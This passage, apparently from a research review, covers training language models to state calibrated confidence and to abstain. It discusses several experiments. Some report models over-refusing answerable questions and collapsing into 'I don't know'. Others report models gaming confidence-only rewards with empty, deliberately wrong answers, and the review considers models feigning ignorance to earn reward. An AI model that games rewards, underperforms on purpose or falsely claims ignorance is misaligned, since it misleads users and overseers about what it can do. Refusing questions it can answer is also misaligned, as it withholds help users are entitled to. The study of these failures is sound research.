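p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c² = (c − p)² + p(1 − p)

The last term doesn't depend on the report, and (c − p)² is smallest when c = p, so the model does best by reporting its true chance. A score with this property is called a proper scoring rule. Another is the logarithmic score, which gives ln(c) for a right answer and ln(1 − c) for a wrong one, so its penalty for a wrong answer grows without limit as c approaches 1.

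### RLCR

*Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) combines the Brier score with a reward for correctness, in a method called RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards). If the model reports confidence c, a right answer earns 1 − (1 − c)² and a wrong one earns −c². When c equals p, the probability that the answer is right, the expected reward is p², which is higher for answers that are more likely to be right.

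Qwen2.5-7B was trained on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each of which requires facts from two different passages. Each question came with eight passages, but two-thirds of the questions were missing one or both of the necessary ones. The model reasoned, answered, analyzed what might be wrong, and then stated its confidence. Training used GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation and without a KL penalty.

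The table compares RLCR with a binary reward on HotpotQA and on six datasets the model had not trained on. To compute the calibration error, Damani and colleagues sorted answers into ten groups by stated confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy. The ranking column gives the chance that a right answer has higher stated confidence than a wrong one, where 50% is no better than guessing.

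| Method | HotpotQA: right | Calibration error | Ranking | Other sets: right | Calibration error | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 54% | 53.3% | 0.40 | 54% |
| Binary reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 50% | 53.9% | 0.46 | 50% |
| Binary reward plus a separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 66% | 53.9% | 0.24 | 58% |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 69% | 56.2% | 0.21 | 68% |

On HotpotQA, RLCR lost about one point of accuracy and nearly eliminated calibration error. The separate classifier is a second model of the same size, trained to predict whether the first model's answers are right. It did almost as well on HotpotQA but worse on the other datasets.

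A model can have a low calibration error even if its confidence doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones. For example, a model that reported 62% on every HotpotQA question would have almost no calibration error, but a confidence threshold would show either all of its answers or none. Its Brier score would be 0.24, compared with 0.21 for RLCR. The ranking column matters more for abstention. The 69% there is clearly better than chance but far from a clean separation.

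On unfamiliar questions, RLCR's stated confidence differs from its actual accuracy by about 21 percentage points on average, and it tends to be overconfident. Software that shows only answers with at least 80% stated confidence could easily show answers that are right only 60% of the time. Damani and colleagues acknowledge that the gap between confidence and accuracy is often still large.

After training on 15,000 mathematics problems, the RLCR model got 72.7% right on mathematics tests, against 72.9% with the binary reward, and RLCR reduced the calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10. Training first on 500 supervised examples of uncertainty analysis reduced the error further, to 0.08, but accuracy on other subjects fell from 50.9% to 43.8%. The model often found the right answer in its reasoning and then wrote an unrelated number as its final answer. Warning against this in the prompt raised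 accuracy to 49.8%.

The reward accounts for most of the improvement in calibration. When Damani and colleagues told the HotpotQA model to skip its written analysis, its calibration error rose only from 0.03 to 0.09, and its responses were less than half as long. Asking the model trained with a binary reward to write such an analysis barely helped. *RL-ARC* (2026) builds on the same reward and also uses the confidence a model expresses during its reasoning.

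RLCR also had a lower calibration error than a model trained with a reward of 0.5 for abstaining, whose error on HotpotQA was 0.31. But this comparison is unfair to the abstaining model, because in the test it was instructed never to abstain and to report a confidence, which its training had never rewarded. A better test would apply a threshold to RLCR's confidence reports and compare the resulting answers, errors and abstentions with the abstaining model's.

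### Training only the report

*Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) trains only the model's confidence rating. The model first answers a question, then treats that answer as fixed and rates its confidence from 0 to 10. PPO trains the rating using a logarithmic score with a limit on the penalty.

On TriviaQA, this cut the calibration error of Llama-3-8B from 0.35 to 0.02 and raised its ranking score from 59% to 86%, while accuracy stayed at 63%. A small classifier trained on the model's internal activations had about the same calibration error and a ranking score of 82%. On medical exam questions, the calibration error fell from 0.45 to 0.11, but on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, it stayed at about 0.29. The ranking scores on these two datasets were 66% and 64%, respectively.

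Training the report separately makes sense when a model already answers well enough and the designer doesn't want to risk changing its answers, but it can't improve them. Damani and colleagues tried a similar scheme with the Brier score, starting from their binary-reward model, and reached a ranking score of only 53% on HotpotQA. They suspect that the binary reward had made the model a poor starting point, and that learning to answer and learning to judge the answers help each other.

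### When getting worse pays

If training can change the answers, scoring only the confidence report can reward the model for giving worse answers. Suppose the reward is 1 minus the Brier score. A model that is right 30% of the time and reports 30% confidence has an expected reward of 1 − 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.79. If it is right only 10% of the time and reports 10%, its expected reward rises to 0.91. A model that is always wrong and reports 0% earns the full reward of 1 because its errors are completely predictable.

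Adding a bonus for each right answer reverses this. The table shows the average reward for honest reports.

| Chance of being right | Report alone | Bonus of 1 | Bonus of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10% | 0.91 | 1.01 | 1.11 |
| 30% | 0.79 | 1.09 | 1.39 |
| 50% | 0.75 | 1.25 | 1.75 |
| 90% | 0.91 | 1.81 | 2.71 |

With a bonus of b, the reward rises with accuracy p at a rate of b − 1 + 2p. Che and colleagues therefore recommend a bonus above 1, which makes the rate positive for every p. Damani and colleagues used a bonus of exactly 1 and proved that it suffices, because the rate is then zero only at p = 0. The difference matters on very hard questions, where raising the chance of success from 0% to 5% adds 0.0025 to the reward with a bonus of 1 and 0.0525 with a bonus of 2.

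A bonus b below 1 still gives the model a reason to abstain. The model can always write "Unknown" with 0% confidence, which is perfectly calibrated because the answer is certain to be wrong. Under the Brier score, this earns more than an honest attempt whenever the chance of success is below 1 − b. A bonus of 0.5 therefore creates the same 50% threshold as the common ternary reward.

Several experiments confirm that this failure occurs in practice. When Damani and colleagues trained their binary-reward model further on the Brier score alone, its accuracy fell to zero, and it gave empty or trivial answers with 0% confidence. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* reports the same result for Qwen2.5-3B on four datasets, with either the Brier or the logarithmic score as the only reward.

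That study also doubled the weight of the Brier score relative to correctness, which is equivalent to a bonus of 0.5. On HotpotQA questions with passages removed, accuracy was 53% on the easy ones and 10% on the hard ones, compared with 63% and 21% under a binary reward. The model was apparently giving up selectively, as the reward encourages. It gave up on almost everything in one mathematics set, but its accuracy hardly changed on another, so breaking the condition can cause the failure but doesn't always. With RLCR's own weights, accuracy stayed within about two points of the binary reward throughout.

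If the confidence score is logarithmic and unlimited, no finite bonus for correct answers guarantees that the model will try to answer correctly. Damani and colleagues showed this in a toy task in which the model guessed the next draw from five options after seeing at most five earlier draws. Trained on the logarithmic score plus a correctness bonus, the model nearly always gave an invalid answer with 0% confidence. With the Brier score instead, it kept guessing and was right 34% of the time. On HotpotQA, however, the model trained with the logarithmic score got 59.5% right and showed no sign of giving up. Limiting how close the scored confidence can get to 0% or 100% removes the problem if the bonus is large enough.

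### Why the report keeps its training signal

Che and colleagues propose this design as a fix for refusal collapse. The training signal towards answering weakens as a model answers less often, but the signal on a confidence report does not. Raising the report c changes the expected reward at a rate of 2(p − c), where p is the true chance that the answer is correct, so the further the report falls below p, the more strongly training raises it.

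The next table shows both effects for a question that the model would get right 95% of the time, with an error penalty λ of 4.5 for the model that can abstain. The two columns measure different quantities, so only the trend within each column is meaningful.

| Chance of answering, or stated confidence | Push towards answering | Push towards higher confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.18 | 0.90 |
| 10% | 0.065 | 1.70 |
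| 1% | 0.007 | 1.88 |
| 0.1% | 0.0007 | 1.90 |

The model also attempts every question, so training always finds out whether it could have answered.

In the simulation where the model trained with an error penalty stopped answering altogether, the best policy answered 47% of questions. A model trained to report its confidence, with a confidence threshold for answering set after training, answered 44% and earned 97% of the best possible score.

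The answering threshold has to stay out of training. Che and colleagues tried a version of the Brier score that treated all confidence reports below the threshold alike, because the software would hide those answers anyway. This removed the training signal below the threshold, and the deployed model did worse.

Their argument applies most directly to a report that the network computes as a number. A model that writes "40%" samples that text from its probabilities like any other word, and training can't reinforce a number the model never writes. Che and colleagues concede that the training signal can therefore vanish for a written report close to zero, but they consider this harmless because language models start out overconfident. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) also points out that a model trained this way learns only from the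 confidence values it happens to sample. A model that almost always writes "95%" could be slow to learn "30%", just as Granite never learned to abstain on MATH.

### The repair in practice

Che and colleagues tested the design, with a correctness bonus of 2, on the question mix that had made their models refuse everything. The design requires the model to answer every question during training, but the model's reported confidence could still fall below the threshold on every question, and users would then see only "I don't know".

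In three runs with Qwen2.5-1.5B, coverage at the 82% threshold rose from 47% to between 78% and 81%, accuracy rose from 43% to 69%, and the Brier score improved from 0.27 to 0.22. A single run with Qwen2.5-7B ended with 98% coverage, 94% accuracy and a Brier score of 0.05.

These results are good evidence that the design avoids collapse, but weaker evidence that the reports distinguish right answers from wrong ones. If the accuracy and Brier scores cover the same questions, always reporting 69% would have given the smaller model a Brier score of 0.21, slightly better than its actual reports did, and always reporting 94% would have given the larger one 0.06. Che and colleagues say that the 1.5B runs establish the direction of the change but don't show that the decisions are near-optimal.

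In addition, the confidence in these runs came from a linear probe of the model's internal activations on the question, not from the model's written output. Che and colleagues blame this probe for much of the smaller model's shortfall and say that they have not tested written confidence. RLCR and *Rewarding Doubt* provide some of the missing evidence, since both trained models to write useful confidence values. But neither used a question mix designed to cause collapse, and neither applied a threshold and counted the resulting abstentions.

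### Does stated confidence mean what it says?

A model's stated confidence may reflect how willing it is to stand by its answer more than how likely the answer is to be right. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) tested this on eight models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Flash. Each model answered a question and rated its confidence. Later it was shown its answer again and chose whether to give it to a user or say "I don't know". It was not told about this choice before rating its confidence.

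The stated confidence predicted the later choice better than it predicted correctness, by an average of 16 points on the ranking measure used above. There was almost no such gap for the probability that a model had assigned to its chosen option. For the four models that answered without reasoning first, Kumaran statistically removed from the stated confidence whatever it shared with that probability. The remainder still predicted the model's choice but predicted correctness no better than chance.

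The internal activations of Gemma 4 showed a similar pattern. Just after the model answered, and before it saw the option to abstain, a probe predicted whether it would later abstain with a ranking score of 94%. A probe that predicted whether the answer was correct reached only 66%.

This is a serious problem for anyone who puts a threshold on an ordinary model's stated confidence, because the threshold would largely reproduce the model's own inclination to answer, which the designer wanted to improve on. However, Kumaran studied models as released, and the rewards in this section directly train the reported confidence to match correctness. *Rewarding Doubt* raised the ranking score from 59% to 86%, which shows that training can strengthen the link between the two considerably. Repeating Kumaran's experiment on a model trained this way would show whether the influence of commitment remains.

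Stated confidence was also somewhat useful in the released models. In those that reasoned before answering, it predicted correctness better than the option's probability did in four of seven comparisons. This may be because a model that has reasoned its way to an answer assigns it a high probability even when the reasoning is unsound.

### Setting the threshold afterwards

Someone still has to choose the threshold, which, like the error penalty λ, should depend on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer. But they can choose it after training, change it at any time and set different thresholds for different users.

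This is possible because RLCR's reward averages over every threshold. Take the scheme with threshold τ, which gives 1 − τ for a right answer, 0 for declining to answer and −τ for a wrong answer. Suppose a program draws τ uniformly at random between 0 and 1 and submits the answer only if the stated confidence c is above τ. A right answer then receives c − c²/2 on average and a wrong one −c²/2. Doubling these gives 1 − (1 − c)² and −c², which are RLCR's rewards for right and wrong answers.

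Training the report is therefore like training on all the thresholds at once, but the model doesn't have to read a penalty in its prompt, which Wu and colleagues' model and Mohamadi and colleagues' model had trouble doing. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* proves a general form of this result, in which some thresholds can count more than others. How much each threshold counts affects whether the model tends toward overconfidence or underconfidence. In the paper's experiments, rewards that punish overconfidence more than underconfidence generally produced less overconfident models, which could be useful where errors have serious consequences.

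If the confidence reports are consistently too high or too low on a company's own questions, the company can move the threshold for answering to compensate. This requires a sample of graded questions but no further training.

### When the model has to decline in its own words

A model trained this way never learns to say "I don't know". This doesn't matter if software processes the model's output before the user sees it, as in a search product that shows short answers or a system that sends doubtful cases to a person. The design suits these uses well, especially when the questions have checkable answers and different users tolerate different risks.

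This design suits a chatbot less well. A reply of several paragraphs contains many claims, and a single confidence score can't show which of them are doubtful. People who download a model and run it without the software that hides low-confidence answers will see every guess. In a longer task, the model may also act on a doubtful answer before any software checks the confidence. The design also saves no computation, because the model has to finish an answer before the software can hide it.

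Unanswerable questions are a further difficulty, because a low confidence doesn't show whether the model lacks a fact or the question lacks a condition. Abstain-R1, by contrast, learned to name what was missing. A designer could accept "not enough information" as a correct answer to such questions, which the model could then give with high confidence. Alternatively, the model could speculate and report a confidence near zero. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* leaves open which is better. For abstention, the first seems preferable, because it gives the user a reason they can act on.

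Damani and colleagues also think abstention rewards can be useful when the main aim is to teach a model to abstain rather than to improve its accuracy.

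## Check whether a claim of ignorance is true

A model that reports its confidence also gives an answer, so the grader can check whether the confidence was justified. If a model answers that Le Bas died in Lyon, the grader compares "Lyon" with "Paris" and marks it wrong. But if the model responds "I don't know", the grader has no answer to check and can't tell whether the model would have named Paris every time or never. A fixed reward for declining to answer is the same in both cases, so a model can collect it on every question without any skill.

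A claim of ignorance is false if the model reliably answers the question when it can't abstain. This differs from over-refusal, which means abstaining when the chance of being right is above the reward's threshold. At an error penalty λ of 100, the threshold is 99%, so a model that is right 95% of the time earns more by abstaining. Abstaining is then not over-refusal, but "I don't know" gives the user a false impression of what the model can do. At λ = 1, the threshold is 50%, so abstaining on a question with a 60% chance of success is over-refusal, but "I don't know" is a fair description.

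The definition leaves out intent because a missing answer can have an ordinary cause. In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with a reward that counted legal citations, legal jargon and length but ignored correctness. On 320 yes-or-no legal questions, the share of responses with a readable answer fell from 90.0% to 10.9%, a drop they call "strategic abstention". But the training also lengthened responses until most filled the 256-token limit, and the prompt asked for the answer at the end, where the limit cut it off. Sahoo and Shenk acknowledge that they can't distinguish a learned preference for not answering from a lack of room. Retesting the model with a higher limit would help settle this.

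### The race between skill and silence

In *Honesty Is a Race*, Nathaniel Bottman and Alexei Oblomkov tried to predict the penalty at which a model stops answering. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on GSM8K, with a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −λ for a wrong or unreadable answer. Before training, 70.1% of the model's answers were right.

For a model with average accuracy p, answering every problem breaks even at a penalty of

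λ* = p / (1 − p)

which is about 2.34 for this model. The simple prediction is that the model keeps answering at penalties below λ* and stops at penalties above it. The table shows the results on 500 new problems after 100 training steps.

| Penalty | λ | Threshold | Runs | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ*/4 | 0.59 | 37% | 2 | 1% and 3% |
| 0.8λ* | 1.88 | 65% | 1 | 3% |
| 1.25λ* | 2.93 | 75% | 1 | 6% |
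| 4λ* | 9.38 | 90% | 2 | At least 99% in both |

The run at 1.25λ* kept answering, although the simple prediction was that it would stop. Bottman and Oblomkov explain this as a race between learning to abstain and learning to answer correctly. At the start of that run, an answer earned about −0.18 points on average and abstaining earned 0, so training encouraged abstention. But training also favored right answers over wrong ones, and the model's accuracy improved. Within 40 steps, its accuracy on the training problems it answered had passed 75%, above which answering earns more than abstaining, so the same reward then encouraged it to answer.

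At 4λ*, an answer lost about 2.1 points on average at the start. The model's accuracy rose to 80% in one run and 77% in the other, but at 80% an answer still lost about 1.1 points on average. Answers disappeared from the training samples between steps 40 and 50 in one run and between steps 40 and 80 in the other. After that, training had no right answers to reinforce, so the model could not improve further. A model therefore keeps answering under a penalty above λ* only if its accuracy passes the break-even threshold before it stops trying to answer.

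Skipping hard problems could also explain part of the rise in accuracy, but it is unlikely to explain all of it, because accuracy rose to 79% even in the runs at λ*/4, where the model hardly abstained.

There were only six runs, and only one tested a penalty just above λ*. None used one between 2.93 and 9.38, so the real tipping point could be anywhere in that range.

The collapsed models probably made false claims of ignorance, since they abstained even on problems that the original model had solved in all eight attempts. Bottman and Oblomkov measured this ability before training, not after, but accuracy had risen before the models stopped answering. Che and colleagues forced their collapsed models to answer, and nearly all of the answers were right.

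### Evidence from logic and code

Most of the experiments in *Honesty Is a Race* use other tasks with a similar choice between a guaranteed reward and a risky one. In the main task, the model is given some facts and rules and must judge whether a conclusion follows from them. Answering that it follows earns a fixed reward, even without a valid proof. Answering that it doesn't follow earns a reward only if the model also lists everything that does follow, and a program checks the list. When the conclusion doesn't follow, the unchecked claim that it does corresponds to "I don't know", and the checked list corresponds to an answer.

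To test whether improvement determines the outcome, Bottman and Oblomkov replaced the check in some runs with a lottery that paid for the list with a probability equal to the model's initial success rate, whether or not the list was right. The average payment was the same at the start, but it did not rise as the model improved. They compared nine pairs of runs in which the sure payment was initially worth more than an attempt. With the real check, five models kept giving mostly honest verdicts, two had not settled either way by the end, and two collapsed. With the lottery, all nine collapsed.

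This is good evidence that improvement rescues a model on the logic task. Bottman and Oblomkov ran no lottery for abstention, so only the timing of the rise in accuracy supports this explanation in that case.

The race suggests a schedule called "generous, then cut". The designer first sets the reward for verified answers high enough to make attempting a problem worthwhile, then lowers it once the model has improved. On the harder version of the logic task, three models trained this way gave the honest verdict on 78–82% of the relevant problems at the end, compared with 20–47% for three models trained with the lower reward from the start.

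The equivalent for abstention would be to start with a small error penalty and raise it once the model's accuracy exceeds the threshold set by the larger penalty. The study did not test this version. The small-penalty runs reached 79% accuracy, at which the rule would allow a penalty of up to about 3.8, so a penalty of 9.38 would still have been unsafe. The model must also still abstain sometimes during the small-penalty stage so that the later stage has abstentions to reinforce, as Gao and colleagues found with KARL.

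The abstention runs used only answerable problems, but the code experiments suggest what might happen if a designer added unanswerable ones. There, a model could call a program correct, which earned a fixed reward without being checked, or call it buggy and give an input to make it fail. Before training, one model called 66% of the buggy programs buggy. That share fell to 26% within ten steps at one setting when the training set also contained correct programs. Training on only buggy programs raised it to 92%, but by step 30 the model was calling every correct program buggy too.

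By analogy, rewarding "I don't know" on unanswerable questions could at first make a model falsely claim ignorance on answerable ones. Leaving out unanswerable questions could teach it to answer everything. The first effect resembles a result in *To Answer or to Abstain*, where training on unanswerable questions made a search agent abstain on many ordinary ones when it had no initial supervised training.

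### An option that invites abstention

Models with no special training to abstain also do so on questions they can answer. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (Ling, Liu and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) tested DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-5.4-nano and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite on 1,000 logic questions. Each question asked whether a conclusion was true or false given some premises, and had a definite answer. Adding "Unknown" as a third option lowered the models' average accuracy from 79.4% to 59.5%, and they chose the new option 34.5% of the time. The study calls this "abstention inflation".

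When Ling and colleagues removed the option to abstain and asked the same models the questions they had declined, about 66% of the answers were right, compared with 50% expected from guessing. The researchers also asked the models whether they had abstained because they were incapable or because the question was objectively unanswerable. The models gave the second reason for 94.6–100% of the abstentions, depending on the model and the set of questions.

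Guessing alone scores about 50% on true-or-false questions, so a result of 66% overstates how much the models knew. Suppose a model either knows an answer or guesses with a 50% chance of being right. If it knows the answers to a share k of the questions, it gets k + (1 − k)/2 right, which equals 66% when k is 32%. On this assumption, the models knew the answers to about a third of the questions they declined and would have guessed on the rest.

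The share of declined questions that the model could answer also varied widely. GPT-5.4-nano abstained on 69.4% of the questions in one of the two sets, which was reasonable given how few answers it knew. Ling and colleagues present this as the clearest case against genuine uncertainty, because the model had gotten 61.9% right without the option to abstain. But 61.9% is not far above chance, and by the same calculation it implies that the model knew only about 24% of the answers. When it had to answer the questions it had declined, it got 52.5% right, which is statistically indistinguishable from guessing. The highest accuracy on declined questions for any model and question set was 83.4%, which implies that the model knew two-thirds of the answers it had declined to give.

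The wording of the option mattered little. Replacing "Unknown" with "Triangular" or "Cerulean" changed the abstention rate by at most 6.2 percentage points. In one response, the model wrote that the premises didn't settle the question and that "Cerulean" would serve as a placeholder for uncertainty. Ling and colleagues argue that models may be imitating the surface pattern of abstention. The result is also consistent with a model being unsure and choosing the only option that doesn't commit it to true or false.

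The effect was almost absent on ordinary four-option questions, where adding "Unknown" lowered accuracy by 1.2 points. The finding is therefore a reason for caution with certain kinds of test, not an estimate of how often models falsely claim ignorance in general.

### Pretence, poor self-knowledge or habit

A false claim of ignorance could be a pretence, in which the model has the information to answer but abstains because abstaining earns more reward. It could also come from poor self-knowledge, or from a habit of producing certain words in certain settings.

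*Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (Park, Meyerson and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that models have poor self-knowledge. The researchers asked models factual questions from TriviaQA and, in separate conversations, whether they knew the answers.

| Model | Right when asked directly | Said it didn't know | Right on those questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.2 | 85.2% | 7.4% | 54.0% |
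| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.7% | 3.7% | 77.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.2% | 17.8% | 81.8% |

On about one question in seven, Claude Sonnet 4.5 denied knowing an answer that it gave correctly elsewhere. Its denials were still somewhat informative, because it was right on 95.7% of the questions it said it knew. Part of the problem may therefore be that it applies a strict standard for saying "yes", rather than that it can't tell which questions it can answer.

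Park and colleagues separate these possibilities with d′, which measures how well a model's yes-or-no reports distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones, regardless of its general tendency to say yes. A d′ of 0 is no better than chance, and 2.5 or more is nearly perfect. The three models scored between 0.68 and 0.95, and the much smaller Gemma3 4B scored 0.04. Limited self-knowledge explains these results better than pretence, because nothing in the test rewarded a claim of ignorance and the models also claimed to know answers they got wrong.

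Habit seems the best explanation for the collapsed models in *Honesty Is a Race*, since a model that says "I don't know" to every problem doesn't need to assess any of them. Habit probably also contributes to abstention inflation. Among the smaller Gemma models, the instruction-tuned versions chose "Unknown" more often than the untuned versions, despite being more accurate.

A simpler explanation for why the models attributed their wrong "Unknown" answers to the question is that they made a logical error. In both question sets, "Unknown" is a standard label for a conclusion that the premises leave open. A model that wrongly chose it had already classified the question as unanswerable, and it repeated that classification when asked for a reason. The models chose "Unknown" for 85.1% of the questions where it was correct, so they were not choosing it at random.

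None of these experiments shows a model hiding an ability that it has recognized. A reward could still encourage this. As with confidence reports, a designer who pays a model only for predicting whether its own answer will be right gives it a reason to fail on purpose and say that it doesn't know. Park and colleagues warn against this form of reward hacking and use the following reward instead:

| Direct answer | Says it knows | Says it doesn't know |
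|---|---|---|
| Right | 2 | 1 |
| Wrong | 0 | 1 |

Under this reward, a model with 90% accuracy earns 1.8 on average by trying and saying that it knows, compared with 1 for failing on purpose. A model with probability p of being right earns 2p on average by saying "I know" and 1 by saying "I don't know", so "I know" earns more when p is above 50%. The reward removes the gain from deliberate errors, but a model that says it doesn't know earns the same whether its direct answer is right or wrong.

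This reward partly solves the grader's original problem, because a separate question tests each claim of ignorance. An ordinary gradient update can't easily link two separate conversations, so Park and colleagues used an evolution strategy. It makes many copies of the model with small random changes, scores each copy on both questions, and moves the model towards the changes that scored well. In Llama 3.2 3B, d′ rose from 0.20 to 0.89. Many of the model's "I don't know" reports were still false, since it got 36% of those questions right, down from 52% before training.

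### Force an answer several times

The forced-answer test should come first, because the definition of a false claim depends on it. The tester takes the questions the trained model abstains on, removes the option to abstain, and samples the same model repeatedly. Testing the model from before training instead would miss anything training had added or damaged.

Even if every sampled answer to a question is right, the model's true success rate may be lower than 100%, especially if there are few samples. The table gives the lowest true rate consistent with a perfect result, at 95% confidence.

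| Samples, all right | Lowest plausible success rate |
|---|---|
| 8 | 69% |
| 16 | 83% |
| 29 | 90% |
| 59 | 95% |
| 299 | 99% |

Eight right answers out of eight therefore can't show that a particular problem is above the 90% threshold in the heaviest-penalty runs of *Honesty Is a Race*. They are stronger evidence about a large group of such problems, most of which the model probably solves nearly every time. Che and colleagues drew 256 samples per question, which was enough to set a lower limit for each question separately.

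Repeated samples also resolve an ambiguity in the abstention inflation result. An average of 66% could mean that a model always gets a third of the questions right and guesses on the others, or that it has a 66% chance of getting each question right and knows none of them reliably. Ling and colleagues call their 32% estimate a strict lower bound on the share of questions the model knows, but in the second case the true share would be zero.

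A high score shows that the model can answer under the test's conditions, but not why it abstained. Those conditions should match the ones under which it abstained, since a longer reasoning limit or a list of possible answers may let it answer questions it couldn't answer before. A low score is even harder to interpret, because the model may never have known the answer, training may have damaged its ability to answer, or it may be failing on purpose. Deliberate failure matters most as a possibility if the training reward depended on such a test.

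### Vary the option to abstain

The next check compares the model's behavior on a set of questions with the option to abstain present, absent and reworded. If abstention changes a lot after an edit unrelated to the subject of the questions, that suggests the prompt is a cause. In experiments by Ling and colleagues, moving "Unknown" to a different position changed the abstention rate by at most 4.1 points, and changing the temperature, which controls how random the sampling is, changed it by at most 7.4 points. Adding the option had a far larger effect.

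The comparison should include questions that have no determinable answer. Without them, a designer might remove an option that causes some false claims of ignorance but also produces many correct abstentions.

This check can't identify which individual abstentions were false, because removing the option to abstain also forces the model to guess. Repeating the question with the option present can't identify them either. Ling and colleagues asked each declined question three more times, and the models declined 66.1% of them every time. They rightly conclude that the effect is not random noise. However, a model that was genuinely unsure would also tend to decline the same questions each time.

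### Ask for a reason and verify it

A tester can ask the model why it abstained, but the reason it gives is only useful if something outside the model can confirm it. If the model says that a question lacks a necessary condition, a person or program can check whether it is missing. Liang and colleagues built such a check into their reward design by giving the full reward only when a grader accepted the explanation.

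Checking whether a model's stated reason for declining is true doesn't show whether the model could have answered. The logic questions that models called unanswerable had definite answers, so the stated reason was false. But a model may still have been unable to find those answers, as GPT-5.4-nano apparently was in most cases.

If the model says it has never learned a fact, the tester has no reference to check that reason against and has to go back to the forced-answer test.

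### Read internal signals

The last check is to examine the model's internal activations, usually with a probe. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov trained a probe on the easier version of the logic task before reinforcement learning and left it unchanged afterwards. In ten runs, the model had almost entirely stopped saying that a conclusion didn't follow, but the probe still ranked cases where the conclusion followed above cases where it didn't, with a ranking score of 92–99%.

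However, the probe's scores had shifted, so at its original cut-off it classified 55–98% of the conclusions that didn't follow as following, in line with the model's new output. A tester who looked only at these classifications could have concluded that the model had lost the distinction. The ranking shows that the information was still present, but not that the model used it or was concealing it. This probe detected whether a conclusion followed, and no similar probe tested whether an abstaining model could solve a mathematics problem.

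Evidence about where "Unknown" arises inside a model is less conclusive. In one version of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo-3 model, the probability of that word rose sharply in the last eight of 33 layers when the prompt offered it as an option. Ling and colleagues interpret this as late layers overriding a correct answer. But they did not read a true-or-false answer from the earlier layers, and an option in the prompt could become more likely near the output for many reasons. They also used a classifier to identify what three commercial models had concluded in their written reasoning before abstaining. It found the correct answer in 40.6% of cases and the opposite in 37.4%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

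Internal signals can also make an error look like knowledge. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) tested LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B on about 12,300 factual prompts. They divided the errors by how strongly the model relied on the subject of the prompt. For example, a model might wrongly say that Barack Obama was born in Chicago because it strongly associates the two names, or it might name a random city for a person it knows nothing about.

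In LLaMA, methods for detecting errors from internal signals or output probabilities had ranking scores of 86–93% on errors that were not based on a strong association, but only 48–69% on errors that were. Training the model to refuse was also less effective for errors based on a strong association. The model learned to refuse only 33% of the prompts that led to these errors, compared with 82% of the prompts that led to the other errors.

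Cheang and colleagues conclude that the signals mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something, not whether what it recalls is true. Suppose a model says it doesn't know where Obama was born, and would answer "Chicago" if forced. A probe might still detect strong recall, which would wrongly suggest that the model knows the answer. Before treating such a signal as evidence that a claim of ignorance is false, the tester needs to force an answer and check that it is right.

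## Measure the result and identify the fault

A forced-answer test shows whether a model could have answered a question it declined. To judge a whole training run, a designer also needs the shares of questions the model got right (R), got wrong (W) and abstained on (U). Researchers combine or supplement these shares in several ways.

| Measure | Calculation | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | R + W | Whether the answers are right |
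| Selective accuracy | R / (R + W) | How many questions the model declined |
| False-refusal rate | Share of answerable questions the model declined | Whether the model could have answered them |
| Abstention F1 | Harmonic mean of abstention precision and recall | Whether the answers are right |
| Rely | (1 − U)(1 − W) + UR | A stated cost for errors |
| RA-F1 | Harmonic mean of selective accuracy and R | A stated cost for errors |
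| Penalized score | R − λW | Which questions the model declined |

The harmonic mean of two numbers is an average that stays low if either number is low. Abstention recall is how often the model abstains when it should, and abstention precision is the share of its abstentions that were called for.

Kirichenko and colleagues focus on recall because the models they tested rarely abstained when they should have answered. Recall alone would be a poor measure for a model trained to abstain, since a model that always abstains scores 100%. The F1 score only partly corrects this. Three of their mathematics and science datasets pair each original question with a copy that lacks its context, so half the questions are unanswerable. On these datasets, a model that always abstains has a precision of 50% and an F1 score of 67%.

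Pan and colleagues use abstention F1 as their main measure, although all their training questions have answers. Their reward trains a model to decline questions when it doesn't know the answer, while the test mostly gives credit for declining questions that nobody could answer. A better score would show that the model had also learned to decline unanswerable questions, but the training could have worked even if the score were poor.

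### The error costs inside Rely and RA-F1

Gao and colleagues compare methods by Rely, which they take from Xu and colleagues. Because the three shares add up to 1, the formula simplifies to

Rely = R + U(1 − U)

Abstaining on one more question adds about 1 − 2U to the score, where U is the fraction of questions the model already abstains on. Answering it adds p, the chance of being right. Answering is therefore better when p is above about 1 − 2U, so the confidence threshold depends on U.

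| Current abstention rate | Threshold | Equivalent λ |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80% | 4 |
| 25% | 50% | 1 |
| 40% | 20% | 0.25 |
| 50% | 0% | 0 |

Once a model abstains on more than 50% of questions, each further abstention lowers Rely, even if the model would certainly have answered wrongly. A model that always abstains and a model that is always wrong both score zero. Rely is therefore unsuitable for tests where a good model should decline most questions.

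*To Answer or to Abstain* introduces Reliability-Aware F1 (RA-F1), which simplifies to 2R / (1 + R + W). Answering one more question raises RA-F1 if the chance of being right exceeds half its current value. At an RA-F1 of 0.585, the best the study reports, this threshold is about 29%, which corresponds to an error penalty of 0.41. Since RA-F1 can't exceed 1, the threshold can't exceed 50%, and the corresponding error penalty can't exceed the reward for a right answer.

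### The same models at different error costs

The table shows penalized scores for Llama-3.1-8B on Natural Questions, in points per 100 questions. The scores are calculated from Gao and colleagues' results for two fixed rewards and for KARL, which rewards an abstention only when no sampled answer to the question is right.

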